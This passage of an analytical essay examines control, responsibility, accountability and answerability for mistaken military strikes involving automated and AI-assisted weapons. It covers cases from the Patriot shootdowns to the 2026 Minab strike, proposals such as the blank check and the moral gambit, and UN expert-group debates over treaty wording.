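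The American military has explained very little. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command would not comment on whether AI had played a role, because an investigation was pending. In May the head of the command, Admiral Brad Cooper, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). The UN investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. In July, senators demanded the inquiry's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections. The elections were on 3 November, and the Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's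 Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. While the findings remain secret, it is hard to judge whether these changes address the cause.

### The four notions side by side

| Strike | Control | Responsibility | Accountability | Answerability |
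|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, Iraq, 2003 (3 dead) | About a minute for the Tornado's attackers, and possibly none over the final launch at the Hornet. The army had more control earlier. | Faults in criteria, training and procedures, with no finding that an individual deserved blame | No punishment in the published findings, but recommendations for change | Detailed British findings after 14 months |
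| Kunduz, 2015 (42 dead) | Plain, for the crew and headquarters | Breaches of the law of armed conflict by some personnel | Discipline for 16 people, no criminal trial, and $6,000 per death | Long redacted report, but no independent inquiry |
| Kabul, 2021 (10 dead) | Plain, after about eight hours of watching | Errors and confirmation bias, but no breach of law found | No punishment. Offers of payment and relocation. | Apology and a briefing. Details of an earlier inquiry emerged through a lawsuit. |
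| Minab, 2026 (at least 157 dead) | People could reportedly have rechecked an old record | Unsettled, and dependent on who saw the warnings | Reports of tighter procedures, but none of a punishment or payment by late November | Findings unpublished and UN letters unanswered |

The Kabul operators had far more time to look at their target than the Patriot crew, yet nobody was punished in either case. The crew at Kunduz also had clear control, and the military did discipline people there. Kunduz differed from Kabul in how investigators viewed the law and what commanders thought the errors deserved. Human control made punishment possible in both cases, but senior officers decided whether to punish.

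Human control and answerability don't always go together either. The Patriot inquiry publicly explained a computer's mistake, while the Pentagon kept its review of the Kabul strike classified even though people made the decisions in that strike. As the British report shows, an explanation doesn't necessarily lead to a penalty. A treaty that put a person in charge of every attack could therefore leave families in the same position as Ahmadi's relatives, with a known chain of command but no one punished. It might still save lives, which is a separate and perhaps better reason to adopt it.

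Not every unpunished strike is a scandal. If Said was right that the people involved in Kabul made an honest mistake, convicting them would have been unjust, as Heller's comparison with human soldiers would suggest. The secrecy is harder to defend, because people can explain an honest mistake more easily than a crime.

### More strikes and fewer traces

Critics of autonomous weapons can accept all this and still argue that autonomy would make the failures more frequent or harder to correct. They may say that human inquiries already work badly and that faster machines will create more cases to investigate.

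Software that makes attacks more accurate can still leave more mistakes uninvestigated if it also increases the number of attacks. Suppose an army attacks 100 targets a month, 2 per cent of the attacks are wrong, and investigators can complete five inquiries a month. They can examine both mistakes. If new software halves the error rate but lets the army attack 1,000 targets a month, there will be ten wrong attacks, and half of them will go unexamined. The war in Iran suggests that such an increase is realistic. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence.

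Machines can also repeat an error before anyone has understood it. Ten days passed between the two Patriot shootdowns, and in that time a third battery's radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at it. The computers' mistakes were not identical, but crews all over the theatre were relying on the same system. By contrast, when a gunship crew fixes on the wrong building, this does not cause every other crew to make the same mistake.

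The strongest evidence for the reply concerns records. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, helicopters attacked a vehicle carrying three farm labourers, killing two and blowing off the third man's arm. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that Maven's image recognition had detected the vehicle after human observers missed it, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. The military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through a book by Katrina Manson, so until then nobody outside the military could have asked whether the software had misled the commander.

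The military may not always know whether AI helped identify a target. After strikes in Iraq in February 2024, an American official boasted that AI had helped identify the targets, but Central Command later said that it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. An army that doesn't record when it uses the software cannot compare its strikes with and without it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides.

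These cases are better evidence about speed and record-keeping than about autonomy. People still made the decision when Maven was used in Syria and Iran. An autonomous weapon could in principle keep a better record than a tired crew, and a slow one that attacked only warships would not overwhelm anybody. But armies buy such systems largely for speed, and the record helps the families only if somebody releases it.

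### Limits of the comparison

The Kabul strike alone is enough to show that clear human control does not guarantee a sanction, but not how often mistaken strikes go unpunished or whether that would happen more often with autonomous weapons. Even if an army punished one human mistake in ten and one machine mistake in a hundred, the four cases would look much the same.

These cases are also unusual. All of them involved American forces and drew attention from journalists, allied governments or a well-known charity, which most mistaken strikes don't get. The military investigated itself in Kunduz and Kabul, so the faults on record are the ones its own officers found and were willing to report, and for Minab even that record is missing.

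The victims also differed. Main and Williams were British officers, and their own government had strong reasons to investigate and the means to do it. That may explain the openness of the Tornado inquiry better than any feature of the Patriot's computer. To isolate the effect of autonomy, researchers would need to compare many strikes by autonomous and non-autonomous weapons, with similar victims and similar armies.

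Shabibi examines American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. However, the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier that year. A rise in civilian deaths could come from the software, the new rules or the larger number of attacks, and the number of strikes that used Maven is still classified.

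## Remedies that supply one notion when another is missing

Critics and defenders of autonomous weapons often propose either that a person approve every attack or that somebody agree in advance to take the consequences if the weapon kills the wrong people. Either remedy can be a good idea, but neither supplies all four notions, and people sometimes propose one to supply a notion that it doesn't.

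### Approving each attack

Suppose the ministry in the example strike adds a video link. When the software classifies a vehicle as armoured, the munition circles, sends back a picture and dives only if the operator approves. She might now save the lorry, which nobody could have done before.

How much this helps depends on how often she notices a mistake. Without her, the chance of at least one wrong attack in 60 launches was about 14 per cent. If she catches 80 per cent of the software's errors, the chance falls to 3 per cent, but if she catches only 10 per cent, it is still about 13 per cent. In both cases her name is on every approval, so a board of inquiry knows whom to summon. Her approval makes it easier to find somebody to hold accountable even when it prevents few wrong attacks.

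People are often bad at checking a computer's work. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of looking for oneself, leads them to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the computer does not flag. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both errors in a simulated flight task in 1999. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than participants with no aid, and some followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

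The operator in the example would have little practice at catching errors. If one recommendation in 400 is wrong and she handles 20 a day, she will see a mistake about once every 20 days, after several hundred correct recommendations. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had also learned to trust their system.

### Moral crumple zones

If the operator approves the attack on the lorry, she is the obvious person to blame. She may then be in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where people attribute responsibility to somebody who had little control over what an automated system did. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents with automated systems, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but a moral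 crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, as EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains.

The phrase "human in the loop" encourages this, because it suggests that a person can always overrule the machine. According to University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, shared control is more complicated in practice. Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, gives the example of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, after which people were quick, often for political reasons, to blame humans for responding badly to unanticipated technical failures.

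However, not every operator who takes the blame is in a crumple zone. In 2018 a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Champagne and Tonkens (2023) recount in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* that the woman behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show, and that prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. Blaming Vasquez may be fair, since she could have watched the road, but it doesn't settle how much blame the engineers deserve.

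So it matters what the operator in the example could see. If her screen showed crates of tomatoes on an open truck, she should have refused. If it showed a grey smudge that any careful person would have taken for a tank, blaming her would be unjust, even though she gave the final approval.

Holland Michel argues that users cannot reasonably be held responsible for machine errors that are practically impossible for them to detect, and that it would not be entirely fair to blame engineers who acted in good faith and did not know of the fault. He concludes that automation is likely to shrink a military's "accountability surface", the degree to which it can hold people accountable for undue harm. A smaller surface matters less if nobody was at fault. He also points out that adding human decisions to the process can make it harder to work out who is responsible. If the ministry adds an approver,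 investigators can question that person too, but everyone else involved can also shift blame onto them.

### Measuring the operator's share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to calculate how much an operator adds. They measure her share of "responsibility" by how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once we know what the automation recommended.

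They measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits. An outcome with probability *p* of happening and 1 − *p* of not happening has the entropy

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Let Y be the software's classification of a vehicle and Z the outcome, attack or no attack. The operator's share is

H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

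The denominator is our uncertainty, before we know the classification, about whether an attack will happen. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. In the model, this remaining uncertainty can come only from the operator.

Suppose the software assesses 1,000 vehicles and recommends attacking 500 and sparing 500. The operator rejects 5 per cent of each kind of recommendation, so she spares 25 vehicles from the first group and attacks 25 from the second. She still attacks 500 in total, so H(Z) is exactly 1 bit. She follows any given recommendation with probability 0.95, so H(Z | Y) is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29 bits. Her share is 0.29, although she has the final say over every vehicle.

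This figure does not depend on whether her changes improve the decisions. Suppose the software is wrong about 5 per cent of the vehicles in each group, so that 25 of the 500 it recommends attacking are civilian vehicles and 25 of the 500 it recommends sparing are tanks. The table compares five operators.

| What the operator does | Her share | Civilian vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every recommendation | 0 | 25 |
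| Corrects every mistake and changes nothing else | 0.29 | 0 |
| Overrules 5 per cent in each group at random | 0.29 | about 48 |
| Tosses a coin for each vehicle | 1 | about 250 |
| Does the opposite of every recommendation | 0 | 475 |

The careful operator and the one who overrules at random have the same share, although the careful operator spares every civilian and the other nearly doubles the number of wrong attacks. The last operator does the most harm, but her share is 0 because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict what she will do.

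Douer and Meyer say they measure causal responsibility, and they warn that falsely calling an operator responsible could expose her to unjust legal liability and self-blame. A high share of causal responsibility doesn't prove that she is guilty. An operator may also have a low share because she approves everything without paying attention, which wouldn't excuse her. The share is an average over many decisions, so it doesn't measure her responsibility for a decision about one particular lorry.

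For a single past event, they discuss an older model that gives each person a share of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly to what other people did, that would have made this person's act decisive. When three people poison a lake and any two doses are enough, N is 1 for each of them, since one of the others would have had to hold back. Each gets a share of one half, and because the shares add up to one and a half, they are not percentages of the blame.

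The ResQu model is more useful for predicting when an approver will make a difference. Douer and Meyer applied it to a weapon that classifies targets and an operator who also has her own information. They assumed she is perfectly rational and knows how good the software is. If the software is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, her share falls below 20 per cent. If it is more than three times as good, her share is close to zero. If both are equally good and fairly accurate, her share is 40 to 60 per cent.

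A small share is not always a sign of automation bias, because a rational operator should usually defer to software that is much better than she is. Yet in later laboratory experiments on the model, participants who were poor at a classification task relied too little on a system that was much better at it. An approver can therefore make a good system worse by interfering, or add nothing by agreeing. Douer and Meyer expect that armies may keep humans in the loop merely to satisfy regulations.

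An operator can still matter if her priorities differ from the designers'. Even when the software is three times as good as she is, her share rises from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent if her threshold for attacking differs from the software's by more than a factor of ten. This could happen if the designers worried mainly about missing tanks and she worries mainly about hitting lorries.

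Approval works best when the operator has information that the software lacks, such as images from a second drone with a sharper camera. She also needs enough time to use it and permission to refuse without harming her career. The model gives her the same share whether the weapon waits for her approval or attacks unless she stops it, but it doesn't account for time. If she has five seconds to react, the ministry's choice between the two matters a great deal.

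### A blank check

Naming a responsible person in advance requires no change to the weapon. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept Sparrow's premise that somebody must be responsible for everything done in war, but reject his conclusion that armies must not use autonomous weapons. They propose that a president or general agree beforehand to take the blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do, in return for the prestige of high office. They call this a "blank check" because the person who signs does not know how much blame and punishment she will face. If nobody will sign, they say, the army must not use the weapons. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse using them.

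They had in mind machines that choose their own ends, which the munition in the example strike cannot do. But an army could use the same arrangement for simpler weapons. The commander might sign a statement accepting responsibility for all 60 launches, including any wrong attacks.

In their original paper, Champagne and Tonkens argued that she would need no causal link to the harm beyond this agreement, because people can create a relation simply by agreeing to it, as they do when they let a word stand for a thing. They compared her to a ship's captain who accepts blame for what her officers do. They acknowledged that scapegoating works similarly, but thought consent removes what is unfair about it.

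Ten years later, Champagne and Tonkens compared the blank check with other ways of finding somebody to blame. They call it framing when a group chooses a person before the harm without asking her. Choosing her afterwards makes her a scapegoat, and someone who volunteers after the harm is a martyr. They reject all three as unjust. For example, they say we should turn away a Hollywood celebrity who asked to go to prison for the genocide in Darfur. They think blame is fair only if the person accepted it freely and before anyone knew the outcome.

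### Can consent make someone blameworthy?

The obvious objection is that agreeing to take the blame does not make you guilty. Champagne and Tonkens quote the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who writes, "If no fault, then no appropriate blame." They also quote Maximilian Kiener, who accepts that people can take on responsibility by declaring it but denies that this can make it fitting to blame a faultless person.

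Champagne and Tonkens reply that the person who signs bears some fault. The machine could not have acted unless somebody had vouched for it, so the harm would not have happened without her signature. She also knew that an autonomous machine might do something terrible, even if she could not know what. They conclude that indirect fault is enough if she accepted it voluntarily, especially when no other fault can be found. This is a change from the original paper, since the signature now matters partly because it helped cause the harm.

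However, a person can help cause a harm without being at fault for it. Two commanders might order the same launches on the same evidence, though only one has signed a blank check. If the launches were reckless, both commanders are to blame, and the signature does not add to the signer's blame. If the launches were justified, neither did wrong in ordering them, and it is hard to see how a signature could change that.

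One of Champagne and Tonkens's own examples, parents who vouch for their grown children's mortgages, suggests a better description of the signature: the signer takes on a debt. A mother who vouches for her son's mortgage must pay the bank if he loses his job and can't pay. But she has done nothing wrong, and the bank has no reason to resent her.

They could answer that the person who signs has made a promise, and that breaking a promise is wrong. They write that she has "promised a happy outcome". But a commander who knows there is a 14 per cent chance of a wrong attack cannot honestly promise that there won't be one. She can promise to explain what happened, to apologise and to resign. If she then refuses to do these things, she is to blame for breaking her word, but still not for the three deaths.

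Consent also justifies some sanctions better than others. An army can reasonably appoint someone on the condition that she resign after a wrong attack, whether or not she was careless. Consent is a weaker justification for prison. If an innocent woman offers to serve her brother's sentence, the court should refuse, even if she offered before he committed the crime.

A person can have a duty to respond to a harm without being to blame for it. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap: Autonomous Systems, the Responsibility Gap, and Moral Entanglement*, gives the example of a child who angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. We expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. We would think less of them if they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might. Goetze argues that computing professionals have a similar duty to take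 responsibility for the systems they build, even if they are not blameworthy for the harm. He adds that strict liability "solves the wrong problem" if the question is who is morally responsible. War torts would therefore not answer that question either, though they might provide the compensation that a family without an income needs.

*What is meant by "an accountability gap"?*, part of a training tool created with Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, makes a similar point using a comparison from a book by Deane Baker. If a dog unexpectedly attacks someone, we hold the owner accountable. The tool concludes that the operator or developer of an autonomous weapon should likewise "remain responsible for its actions". That is a sensible rule if "responsible" means liable to pay or to face an inquiry. But the comparison does not support blaming the operator or developer, because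 a careful owner may owe damages without having done wrong.

The training tool also has a more helpful example, in which you look after a neighbour's dog and the neighbour leaves a note about its food but doesn't mention that it dislikes postmen. If the dog bites the postman, you and the neighbour must both answer for it. Similarly, a commander's signature should not protect a ministry that never told her how the munition behaves in traffic.

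*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, an institute of the American defence department, goes further. It attributes any accountability gap that AI creates to a deliberate or negligent choice by an institution. This is plausible for accountability, since a state can always pass a law that makes somebody liable. It is less plausible for responsibility, because an institution cannot make an innocent person deserve blame by deciding that they do.

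### The moral gambit

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made a related proposal in 2022, which they call a "moral gambit". *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski 2023) describes it in detail. The people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon know that it may do things nobody can predict. If they go ahead, they must voluntarily accept moral responsibility for those effects too, as individuals and not as representatives of an organisation.

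Taddeo and Blanchard regard the blank check as responsibility in name only. They want the people who accept responsibility to have played a key part in what happened and to understand the weapon. They also call for audits, checks on how predictable the weapon is, and a procedure for correcting mistakes. They would allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, so it could not justify the example strike.

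These conditions improve the decision to use a weapon and remove the excuse of ignorance. But the blank check objection still applies, because accepting responsibility beforehand does not make a justified risk wrongful.

Chomanski raises a practical objection. He imagines Jay, a high-ranking officer who takes the gambit on a non-lethal weapon that then causes serious damage. Chomanski proposes that if Jay is morally responsible, he should face some adverse consequence unless there is a strong reason to spare him. This is a reasonable link between blame and accountability, but Chomanski doubts that Jay would actually face such a consequence.

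The Kabul strike is his main example, because commanders recommended punishing nobody. He also quotes a 2014 Amnesty International report on civilian deaths in Afghanistan. It found that the American military justice system relied largely on soldiers' own accounts, although soldiers had little reason to report possible crimes. Commanders decided whether a case went to trial, even though an investigation might call their judgement into question. Chomanski doubts that outsiders would make up for this. Voters and politicians know little about foreign policy, and he cites a 2010 count that found only ten reporters covering the Pentagon full-time. Damage from non-lethal weapons would attract even less attention than ten deaths in Kabul.

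If the army did enforce the gambit, Chomanski fears that officers might become too cautious. He compares them to the US Food and Drug Administration. People blame the agency when it approves a dangerous drug, but hardly anyone blames it for people who die while waiting for a good one. In the early 1980s, its reviewers were ready to recommend a new kind of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. A supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

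Chomanski admits that soldiers may tolerate more risk than officials who approve drugs, but he still sees signs of the same problem in United Nations peacekeeping. He quotes two legal scholars who complained, 20 years after the Srebrenica massacre, that peacekeepers feared penalties for action more than for inaction.

The example strike shows how this could happen. If the commander faces punishment for any wrong attack, launching 60 munitions gives her a 14 per cent chance of being punished, even if the launches are justified. If she holds fire and the enemy tanks shell a town, nothing she has signed makes her liable. Champagne and Tonkens answer a similar worry by saying that armies could use less autonomous machines instead, but a commander may not have any available. An army could reduce the problem by reviewing her decision whether or not she launches, and punishing her only if it was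 unreasonable.

### The wish to punish somebody

If a signature doesn't create guilt, why does it seem to help? One explanation comes from Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, a 2016 paper about everyday robots, not weapons. John Danaher argues as follows:

1. When an agent causes a harm, people look for somebody who deserves punishment.
2. Robots will cause more and more harm.
3. So people will want to punish the robots, or those they associate with the robots, such as manufacturers.
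4. But neither the robots nor these people will deserve it.
5. So the wish to punish will have no proper target.

Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap. He distinguishes it from a lack of compensation, which strict liability or an insurance fund could remedy. He supports the first premise by citing evidence that people readily see agency behind events, that all human societies punish, and that people tend to match a punishment to what the wrongdoer deserves, not to how well it would deter others. The fourth premise is more doubtful as a general claim. It relies on Danaher's strict standard that only people who intended the harm, or were reckless or grossly negligent, deserve retribution, and some manufacturers will meet that standard.

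The retribution gap helps to explain why people feel that somebody must be to blame after a case like the farmyard strike, but it does not show that they are right. It also makes the blank check look more dangerous, because the person who signs is a convenient target for that feeling. Punishment may satisfy people's anger even when the target is very unsuitable and not guilty. Champagne and Tonkens recall that in 1386 the people of Falaise, in France, dressed a pig that had harmed infants in a new suit of clothes and hanged it in front of a crowd.

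Markus Kneer and Markus Christen tested some of these reactions in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024). They gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story based on Sparrow's case, in which an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. Kneer and Christen concluded that the idea that nobody might be responsible conflicts with people's strong inclination to punish.

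This need not contradict Elish's finding that the nearest human takes too much of the blame, because the two studies covered different situations. Kneer and Christen asked people with no stake in the matter about an invented machine that appears to make decisions. After a real accident, a company or an army may have reasons to protect its machine, and reporters need a person to write about. The survey is also weak evidence of how people would assign blame when a munition mistakes a lorry for a tank, because they may be less inclined to blame a machine that has simply made an error.

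Other experiments suggest that people blame machines and humans on different grounds. Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha ran three studies with 1,153 participants, published as *Blaming Humans and Machines* in 2023. Participants blamed designers and users more when the harm seemed greater or more unfair, but this had little or no effect on how much they blamed the AI system. The system's explainability did not affect how much they blamed anyone. All these surveys measure whom people blame, and a majority can be wrong about who deserves blame.

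### When naming somebody works

Naming a person in advance works well when there is nobody to give an account, pay or put things right. This person needs access to the test records, a budget for compensation and the power to stop the launches. Without these, she is like the airline desk agent who can neither explain nor help, and she has only agreed in advance to be another crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she could not control.

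Preparation can also give a commander some of the control that a signature alone does not. Devitt suggests an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients set out what doctors should do if they can no longer decide for themselves. Before deployment, commanders would work with a weapon in trials and simulations until they were confident that it could identify lawful targets. A simulation could slow down a weapon that acts too fast for people to follow, or speed up one that patrols for weeks, so that commanders could judge its behaviour at a human pace. They would then set out in writing what the weapon may do.

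For the commander, simulated harvest traffic could serve the same purpose as test flights over busy farm roads. If she had watched the software attack three lorries in an afternoon of testing and had signed anyway, she would be to blame for the deaths. Holland Michel recommends that armies also list in advance the ways a system and its users might fail, and ask of each, "With whom would the buck stop?" If the software misread a lorry, the answer might be the commander if she had seen the warning signs, and the ministry if it had kept them from her. If nobody could have known, the state could still pay the families and name an official to explain the strike.

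## How treaty drafts and military directives join the four notions

The states in the Group of Governmental Experts have been trying to agree on rules for every army. Their texts often put control, responsibility and accountability in the same sentence, joined by words such as "since" or "to promote". Each of these words implies an argument, and some of the arguments fail.

### The guiding principles of 2019

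In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, some of which appear in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Under principle (b), humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under principle (d), states must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using such weapons, including by operating them within a responsible chain of human command and control.

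Principle (b) bases a conclusion about responsibility on a claim about accountability. If "responsibility" means blame, the claim doesn't support the conclusion. The commander in the example strike isn't guilty just because no court can fine or imprison the munition. The principle makes better sense if "responsibility" has Hart's role sense. It then means that humans must keep the job of deciding on the use of force because people can face a court and machines can't. That is a decent reason for a policy, but it doesn't show that anybody deserves or will receive punishment after a particular strike.

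In principle (d), "responsible" has yet another sense. A responsible command, in the law of armed conflict, is one whose officers answer to the party they fight for and can discipline the soldiers below them. According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, China's delegate objected to the word because it expresses a subjective judgement. He was apparently reading it as praise, as in "responsible use". (These transcripts are automatic and unofficial, so they may contain errors.)

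### Humans are responsible "since" machines cannot be

The chair's draft of 18 December 2025 deals with responsibility and accountability in its section V. According to the first paragraph of the GGE on LAWS draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable for their decisions about these weapons, "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Both halves of the sentence now use the same two words, which removes the mismatch of 2019. But readers may still take it as the following argument:

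> No machine can be responsible or accountable for the deaths.
> So some human is responsible and accountable for them.

The conclusion follows only if somebody is always to blame. Nobody can transfer blame for a flood to the river, but there may be nobody to blame for it. In the example strike, the first line is true and the second may be false.

The draft itself claims less than this. It makes people responsible for *their decisions*, such as the commander's decision to launch 60 munitions. A court or a superior may judge that decision even if machines could be accountable too, because two parties can both be accountable for the same thing. The clause beginning with "since" therefore adds no support, but it does mean that a ministry could not escape a claim by saying that the software was responsible. Bangladesh's delegate made this point on 2 September 2026, according to another United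 Nations transcript, when he said that autonomy must never become "a legal shield". He added that commanders, programmers, operators and manufacturers are not automatically liable.

Pakistan supported the same paragraph because, on its reading, states are responsible for the consequences of their decisions as well as for the decisions themselves. Responsibility for consequences is the difficult question in the example strike, since everyone can agree that the commander is responsible for ordering the launches and still disagree about whether she is responsible for the three deaths.

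The United States wanted to delete "and accountable" from the first half of the sentence and to mention only accountability in the second half. The sentence would then say that humans remain responsible since accountability cannot pass to machines, which would restore the mismatch in principle (b). The American delegate said this wording reflected the correct understanding of the two terms.

### Separate duties under one heading

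The rest of section V contains four duties, which concern different notions.

| Duty of the state | Notion | What it would mean for the example strike |
|---|---|---|
| Ensure individual accountability | Accountability | Somebody must be open to sanction, but perhaps nobody has earned one |
| Provide clear interfaces, instructions and training | Control, and the knowledge on which blame depends | The commander would have learnt how the software behaves in traffic |
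| Prevent and suppress violations of the law | Control beforehand, accountability afterwards | Sanctions only if somebody broke the law |
| Investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations | Answerability, and accountability if action follows | The army must find out what happened, but need not tell the families |

If everybody acted properly, a state could literally fulfil the duty to ensure individual accountability only by punishing an innocent person. When the group debated a later version of the paragraph on 2 September, Canada's delegate warned that the wording could seem to require states to guarantee an outcome, and proposed that they "take measures to ensure" accountability instead. A state could do that by keeping courts and military police able to investigate and prosecute.

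Türkiye preferred "should ensure". It accepted that individuals can be criminally responsible for international crimes, but considered it unsettled which individual is responsible when a system selects and attacks a target without human intervention. Norway refused to weaken "must" because it saw the paragraph's purpose as avoiding an accountability gap as machines take over human tasks. A stronger verb cannot guarantee that there is a guilty person to try, but it can oblige a state to have a working court, which Canada's wording would do more clearly.

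Chile separated the notions more carefully than most. Its delegate said the statement that individuals remain responsible must not create liability without the usual legal elements. She called the chain of command a useful safeguard, but warned against confusing it with the rules on individual liability or discipline. The example strike has a sound chain of command, from the ministry through the commander to the operator, but there may still be nobody in it who can be punished.

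The draft recommends training "to promote human responsibility and accountability". Training removes the excuse of ignorance and gives a court or a superior a standard to judge people by. If the commander had learnt that the software misreads lorries in low sun, her training would be evidence against her if she had launched at dusk anyway, and in her favour if she had followed it.

The duty to investigate comes closest to giving the families an explanation. It requires "effective internal mechanisms", and Pakistan's delegate stressed the word "internal" to reassure states that feared interference. He pointed out that the paragraph prescribes no forum, procedure or institution. Russia still wanted to delete the paragraph, which it called an attempt to interfere in domestic affairs, and the United States argued that it turned a good practice into an obligation. Even if every state had accepted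 the paragraph, an army could have satisfied it with a secret report to its own generals. The Pentagon, for example, investigated the Kabul strike and classified the result.

The list of those who remain responsible also leaves out companies. In the example strike, the paragraph would cover individual engineers but not the developer as a firm. France wanted each state to make sure that the people and "legal entities" it directs or controls obey international law. That wording might cover a developer, depending on how closely the ministry directed its work.

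### Whether accountability needs control

Campaigners have tied accountability to control more closely than the draft does. *Statement on Box V* (2026), a comment on section V by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, argues that people can be held meaningfully responsible and accountable only where humans keep meaningful control of the weapons. This makes control a necessary condition. The coalition did not claim that control is sufficient, and the Kabul strike would be a counterexample to that claim.

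Even as a necessary condition, control matters more for some kinds of accountability than for others. A court should not convict an operator over the destruction of a lorry that she could not have seen or spared. But parliament can cut the ministry's budget and the state can pay for the damage, even if nobody controlled the munition after launch. Stop Killer Robots could reply that such measures are not *meaningful* accountability. If "meaningful" means that the accountability presupposes human control, the claim that meaningful accountability requires control is true by definition. The same problem arises with definitions of control that already include responsibility.

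Other states say that existing law is enough. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, oppose new legally binding instruments for this reason. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, said that others want new rules to bridge supposed accountability gaps. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate told the group on 1 September that the law of armed conflict is sufficient to regulate the use of any weapon with autonomous capabilities.

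That statement concerns rules of conduct. It could be true even if the families had no way to obtain redress, because a law can specify exactly what a commander must do and still provide no remedy when she complies and people die. A state can also oppose a treaty without believing that the law is complete. Türkiye, for example, opposed any step towards a binding instrument while describing the attribution of individual criminal responsibility as unsettled.

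A rule about control could improve accountability in a more modest way than Stop Killer Robots suggests. Suppose a treaty required every loitering munition to have a recall signal. After the example strike, the victims' government would only have to show that the munition lacked one, instead of arguing about which precautions were feasible. The attacking state would have breached the treaty and would owe reparation, whether or not anyone had committed a crime.

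The control measures in the December draft would not have had this effect. The commander kept the strike within limits of target type, time, area and number, and the chain of command was intact. The draft also calls for weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that can destroy or neutralise themselves. The munition meets that condition because it destroys itself when it finds no target, but this does not protect people in a lorry that it attacks. The victims' government would have to rely on the draft's ban on weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would then have to argue again about whether one wrong attack in 400 launches was acceptable.

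### "Human judgement and control" or "control and human judgment"

On 1 September 2026 the group spent much of the day on a change in word order. The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The chair had since suggested "control and human judgment".

Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase could suggest that a human must control the system continuously. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs, and that the essential thing is human judgement in applying the law. Pakistan preferred the old word order because, its delegate said, describing only the judgement as human might lead a reader to think that a machine could control itself. The ICRC said that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

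The chair's new text also allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine", from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the weapon's use will comply with the law. Pakistan's delegate feared that this determination could replace control. A state might meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it could not constrain what the weapon then did. He distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act.

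In the example strike, the commander may have taken every care and so deserve no blame, but after the launch nobody had any capacity to save the lorry. A court could decide whether to blame her by applying a treaty that required care, and the ministry could work out what kind of munition to buy from one that required capacity.

Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgement throughout the system's operation. Singapore objected that nobody could intervene meaningfully in air defence, where incoming missiles may arrive within seconds. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway replied that the proposal did not demand constant control. If the law requires a new judgement because circumstances have changed, somebody must be able to apply that judgement to the system at that time.

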